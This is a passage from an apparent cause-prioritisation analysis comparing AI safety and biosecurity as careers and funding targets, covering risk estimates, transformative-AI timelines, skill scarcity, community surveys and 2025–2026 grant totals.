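Removing all the biological risk would raise this to 75%, a gain of 1.5 points. Removing all the AI risk would raise it to 98%, a gain of 24.5 points. This makes AI about 16 times as important as biology, rather than 12.5 times, and raises the break-even from 2 to 2.6. This modest change disappears for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because those people would gain years of life even if AI went wrong later.

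The quality of the surviving future could matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that a future under human control has an even chance of being worth only half of what it could be, depending on how people handle AI. The expected loss is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19 points, nearly as much as the 25 points from catastrophe. A generalist willing to change fields could instead move to a project within AI that addresses this. Todd estimates that only tens of people focus on preventing the use of AI to seize power, which suggests that parts of AI are as short of people as biosecurity is.

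### Timing

Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may be a few years away. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) cites this possibility as a reason for faster grants and describes a team that plans specifically for transformative AI arriving that soon. Snyder-Beattie wants to carry out the Four Pillars plan in about two and a half years. He says the deadline is partly ambition, but that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up the creation of biological weapons would justify moving fast.

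If transformative AI arrives soon, slow biosecurity projects lose more of their value than fast ones. For example, a respirator stockpile might be ready in two years and last for 20, while a research programme might take eight years to produce anything. Suppose that neither matters once transformative AI arrives, because the AI either defeats disease or ends human control. If it arrives in 25 years, the stockpile gives 20 years of protection and the research gives 17. If it arrives in five years, the stockpile gives three years and the research gives none.

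Those three years could still be worth a great deal. If AI helps attackers before it helps defenders, much of the biological risk would fall in the last few years before the transition. But a donor shouldn't raise the 1 to 3% estimate to reflect this, because Cotra says Snyder-Beattie's numbers already account for short timelines.

People disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders first. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who counted the people in biosecurity expects attackers to gain more in the near term. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues that societies need to use AI to strengthen their defences faster than AI increases the risk, and the company launched a programme in May 2026 to help trusted developers do so. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, which recommends wider use of the company's own models. Even if AI speeds up drug design, masks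 will still need to be stockpiled before an emergency.

| Expectation | What it implies for biosecurity | What it implies for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI within a few years, helping attackers first | Stockpile masks and prepare clean air now | Safeguards against misuse are valuable even if they only delay attackers |
| AI within a few years, helping defenders first | Cover the gap, and leave much of the drug research to AI | A stronger case for AI safety, because safe AI would do part of biosecurity's work |
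| AI decades away | Research, training and new institutions regain their value | Slow research regains its value too, and the choice depends more on the size of each risk |

The same reasoning applies to careers. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in virology is betting on the last row, but an engineer who joins a respirator project can contribute before any of these deadlines.

### Scarce skills and personal fit

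Biosecurity is mainly short of people with skills outside biology. Todd says it most needs people who can build organisations and engineer things, such as cheaper protective equipment or wastewater monitoring, along with people in government and policy. Cotra mentions mechanical engineering, materials science and physics. Snyder-Beattie was looking for someone to lead a non-profit that would make and distribute masks, and for grantmakers who could find the right people to run projects. He makes very few grants by waiting for applications.

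AI safety needs machine learning researchers, but it now seems to need generalists about as much as biosecurity does. Coefficient Giving says both fields have more promising projects than people to work on them, and in 2026 it started Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organisations. This weakens John's argument, because the entrepreneurial people who would have been unusually valuable in biosecurity a year or two ago may now be about as scarce in AI safety.

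Scarcity matters because an employer with a good second candidate loses little if the first goes elsewhere. In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism and asked how much money would make up for various hiring losses. For a senior post, respondents wanted an average of about $455,000 to accept their second choice, but $1.45 million to leave the post empty. By these figures, someone who takes a job that a good runner-up would have filled adds about a third as much as someone who takes a job nobody else would do. The fraction is rough, because respondents found the questions hard and their answers varied enormously. Even so, a threefold difference is larger than the break-even factor of 2 at Cotra's midpoints.

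80,000 Hours says that the ranking of problems usually shouldn't settle the choice alone, and that a background in biology or much stronger motivation could make biosecurity the better option. If the two causes are equally tractable, biosecurity is the better choice, by a rough break-even calculation, for someone who would be more than twice as productive there using Cotra's midpoints, or nearly five times as productive using her largest gap. Differences that large are common between a specialist and a beginner, but probably rare between two jobs that use the same general skills.

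People who can't tell which field suits them could try a short project in each. Those who don't want to choose can work on policy where the causes overlap, since the skills are similar, as 80,000 Hours notes.

### How people concerned with both rank them

A 2024 survey of about 1,850 people in effective altruism asked how much priority each of several causes should get. About 35% called AI a top priority, and 15% said the same of biosecurity. But another 47% placed biosecurity just below the top, so its average rating was only slightly lower than AI's. AI's rating had risen since 2022 while biosecurity's had fallen, and the people most involved in the movement rated AI more highly than others did.

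Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 leaders and asked how they would divide the movement's money over five years. On average they would give 26.8% to AI and 8.2% to biosecurity, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%. The organisers chose the participants partly for their role in decisions about branding and funding, and gave them only 30 minutes for the whole survey.

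These surveys are good evidence of what the movement believes but weak evidence about which cause deserves more support. Most respondents have read the same few writers, so their agreement doesn't amount to hundreds of independent judgements.

### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its funding for both causes. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. When Coefficient Giving invited new biosecurity proposals that spring, it gave expected progress in AI as a reason.

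These sums make older estimates of neglectedness outdated. The 2026 commitments to AI safety are about four times the $250 million a year estimated from headcounts for the whole field, although some of the grants cover several years. Biosecurity's $150 million is almost four times the 2024 estimate of what all foundations together gave for worst-case work. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is a shortage of its own staff, not money. If money keeps growing faster than the number of capable people, an extra worker will become more valuable relative to an extra dollar in both fields.

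The balance between AI safety and biosecurity barely changed, from 5.6 to 1 in 2024 to 5.4 to 1 in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund leans further towards AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which covers the 89 organisations the fund recommended, about 86% of the roughly $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

How a funder divides money between the two causes implies a view of their relative tractability. If returns are logarithmic, a donor who was the only funder of both fields would divide the money in proportion to each field's scale times its tractability. The last column of this table shows the ratio of biosecurity's tractability to AI safety's that would justify each division, if the risk from AI is 12.5 times as large as the biological risk.

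| Division of money | AI ÷ biosecurity | Implied tractability of biology, relative to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders surveyed in 2024 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 12 | 1.0 |

None of these funders acts alone, so we can't tell from these figures what each one believes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund might think biology is very tractable but leave it to Coefficient Giving, or it might have received few good applications.

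The British government, by contrast, leans towards biosecurity. Its October 2026 package includes £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye. A government also has to prepare for natural outbreaks that would kill thousands of voters, so it has reasons to fund biosecurity that a donor concerned only with extinction does not have.

Other new funders have put the two causes in one programme. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for the risks of emerging technologies, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Fortune (2026) reports a much larger pledge from the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which had already committed $25 billion in October 2025. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor says the foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, but this also covers medical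 research, jobs and community programmes. Its "AI resilience" programme includes biosecurity, the safety of AI models and work on how AI affects children. The announcement doesn't divide the money among them, so the foundation's priorities will become clear only as it makes grants.
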